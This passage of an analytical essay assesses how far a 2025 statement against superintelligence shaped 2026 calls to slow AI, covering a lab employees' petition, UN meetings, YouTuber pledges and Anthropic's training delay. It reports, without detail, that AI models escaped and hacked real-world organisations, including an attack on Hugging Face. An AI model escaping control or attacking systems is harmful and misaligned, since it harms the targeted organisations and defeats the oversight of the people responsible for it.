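Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, backed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition on 4 August. In his office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), he said that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped and "indiscriminately hacked real-world organizations", and he called for mandatory rules. A month later, in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called similar incidents a "warning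 shot". They also wanted governments to coordinate the pace of development.

### World leaders and YouTubers

In September the argument reached the United Nations. On Monday the 21st a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards on AI were "unravelling", and referred to the attack on Hugging Face. The same day 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. On Tuesday the secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell speech, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On Wednesday Altman and Amodei, one of whom ran the company whose AI had carried out the attack, briefed the Security Council with Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. They asked for common tests and better reporting of incidents.

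A group of heads of state followed on 28 September with "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", published by the office of Finland's president. In FLI's reply, *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) welcomed the call as the first time heads of state had recognised that companies could not manage the risks of AI alone. He wanted more, including binding oversight and investment in hardware that could verify an agreement between the United States and China. He also feared that governments might protect the companies from lawsuits in return for their cooperation. Brakel wrote that leaders had called for an international institution and that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had proposed on-site inspectors.

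The Center for AI Safety tried to reach people who don't follow the UN by recruiting YouTubers for its Team Human pledge. They included the engineer Mark Rober, with 83 million subscribers, and the science channel Kurzgesagt, with almost 26 million. The pledge states that "AI is moving faster than our ability to control it" and calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The center planned to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in autumn 2026.

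Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* advertises creators with more than 300 million subscribers in total. The actual audience is smaller because many people subscribe to several of these channels, and subscribing is not an endorsement. The creators' reasons vary as much as those of the Statement's signatories. One cited the models that escaped in July, another wanted to protect the environment, and a third was worried about misinformation.

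On 18 November the center published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The signatories accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers added that in February the company had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Tegmark signed, along with people who want AI to develop faster. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Anthropic was an odd target because Amodei had perhaps done more than any other chief executive to make a slowdown respectable, though a company that warns about a danger while creating it is also the easiest to accuse of hypocrisy.

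### How much did the Statement cause?

Many people were calling for limits on AI a year after the Statement, but not necessarily because of it. The best evidence of its influence would be a direct reference to it in a later call for limits. A shared signatory is weaker evidence, since that person may have supported limits before signing either one.

| Development in 2026 | Reference to the Statement | Known overlap | What organisers or supporters pointed to |
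|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Human AI Declaration | Repeats its demand | FLI and many signatories | Harm to children, lost jobs, concentrated power |
| Pacing the Frontier | None | Leo Gao; a founder of FLI | Automated AI research and, for some, the breach |
| UN week and the heads of state's call | None that FLI mentions | None | The breach, in the UN panel's case |
| Team Human | Links to it and paraphrases both conditions | None | Loss of control, including the breach |
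| Statement on Anthropic | None known | Tegmark | Anthropic's own conduct |

The Statement clearly influenced the Declaration, since FLI organised both, reused the demand and kept many of the same allies. But the Declaration might have happened anyway. Bannon was already fighting the AI companies alongside left-wing Democrats before October 2025, and FLI had spent more than a year cultivating religious leaders. The Statement probably helped by giving these people something to do together, which made it easier to invite them to New Orleans.

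Team Human also used the Statement directly. The center tells visitors that they are joining "hundreds of Nobel Prize winners, AI experts, and heads of state" who want no smarter-than-human AI until scientists and the public agree. This exaggerates the list, since FLI had counted eight laureates by the end of October 2025 and the best-known head of state, Mary Robinson, left office in 1997. But a year later, the center evidently still thought the names would impress people. In March, Sanders's office similarly quoted the Statement in his bill on data centers.

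The Statement's influence on the laboratories is much harder to find. The employees' petition does not mention it. When Anthropic endorsed the petition, it referred to its own research on self-improvement, and OpenAI wrote about the acceleration of AI development. Axios attributed the growing support for a slowdown to Mythos, Anthropic's June warning and the July breach. It did not name the Statement, though it added that such a campaign had once belonged to "AI skeptics, academics and local data center opponents".

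Earlier letters had put off some employees. Vie McCoy of OpenAI called the petition "the first of this sort of letter that I find meaningfully reasonable" and stressed that she did not want to stop. The organisers chose the word "pacing", which Mowshowitz praised because it avoided the associations of "pause" and "shutdown". If FLI's letters influenced this choice, they may have done so mainly by showing what wording laboratory employees would not sign.

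The breach does not fully explain the petition either. The petition was published only seven days after OpenAI's disclosure, which left little time to agree on a text with rival companies and collect over a thousand signatures. That is possible in an emergency, but the organisers more likely began earlier, perhaps after Anthropic's June warning. The text is about automated research and does not mention hacking. Few of the signatories who left comments named the breach, though Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, called it a "clear and undeniable warning sign". The breach probably persuaded some people to sign a petition that was already being prepared.

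AI's general progress is another likely cause. On the day FLI launched the Statement, O'Brien recalled that mathematicians had recently ridiculed an OpenAI researcher for boasting that ChatGPT had solved open problems, when it had only found answers already online. A year later, OpenAI's models had proved one of the central conjectures of analysis. Many engineers did not need the Statement to tell them that AI was moving fast, because they saw it in their own work. Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote that a year earlier he still wrote his own code, but now gave Claude instructions and let it run the experiments.

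The most plausible case for a wider influence rests on common knowledge. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, commented on the petition that once people in China, the United States and the laboratories all see that the others also want to slow down, "that's when coordination becomes possible". FLI had hoped its list would work this way. The Statement may have made opposing superintelligence a little less embarrassing, and so made more people ready to speak when the disclosures came. But Klingner was describing what his own petition might achieve, and he didn't credit an earlier one. The Statement also didn't visibly change public opinion, since the share of Americans more worried than excited about AI was about the same in 2026 as in 2023.

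Researchers could investigate this properly by asking the petition's signatories what moved them, as Struckman and Kupiec did after the pause letter. Until they do, the disclosures and the speed of AI's progress explain the laboratories' change of tone better than the Statement does. If FLI had never published it, the employees would probably still have written their petition, but Team Human and the Declaration would at least have been different.

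It is harder to tell whether the Statement influenced the heads of state, because diplomats rarely explain where they get their ideas. FLI could have claimed some credit in its two commentaries on the UN meetings, but neither mentions the Statement. Aguirre connected the UN panel's warning to the breach.

### No ban, and no halt

No government is known to have enacted the prohibition by early December 2026. In September, Aguirre was still asking all the countries meeting at the UN for basic licensing. On 23 September, Sanders and Casar unveiled their US bill to ban superintelligence permanently (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*), but it remained a proposal. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, had called the idea "a profound mistake" that would delay medical breakthroughs and keep costs high for families.

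No parliament elsewhere is known to have gone further. Several British and European parliamentarians signed the Statement as individuals, and FLI's list includes seven former members of Congress. Team Human links to a separate appeal by ControlAI, a campaign group that also endorsed the Declaration, as evidence that lawmakers are "starting to wake up". Signing an appeal does not commit a legislator to vote for a law.

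Frontier development continued throughout the year. Fortune (2026) reported that in September OpenAI was still pursuing recursive self-improvement, though the company admitted it did not yet know how to safely do everything it hoped to. Some researchers want self-improving AI because it might discover how to align later systems. Others fear that its other abilities would grow faster than its safety.

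In its policy proposals, OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening yet and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". Like the Statement, this is a prohibition with a condition. But OpenAI did not propose requiring public approval, and the condition would not stop the company from automating much of its research under human supervision in the meantime.

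AI companies also kept releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it set a record on the research group Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. Google released Gemini 4 Neon nine days later.

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. It was closer to a voluntary pause than anything FLI obtained in 2023. But smaller experiments continued, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Amodei decided how long to wait, and the training can begin without the agreement of scientists or the public.
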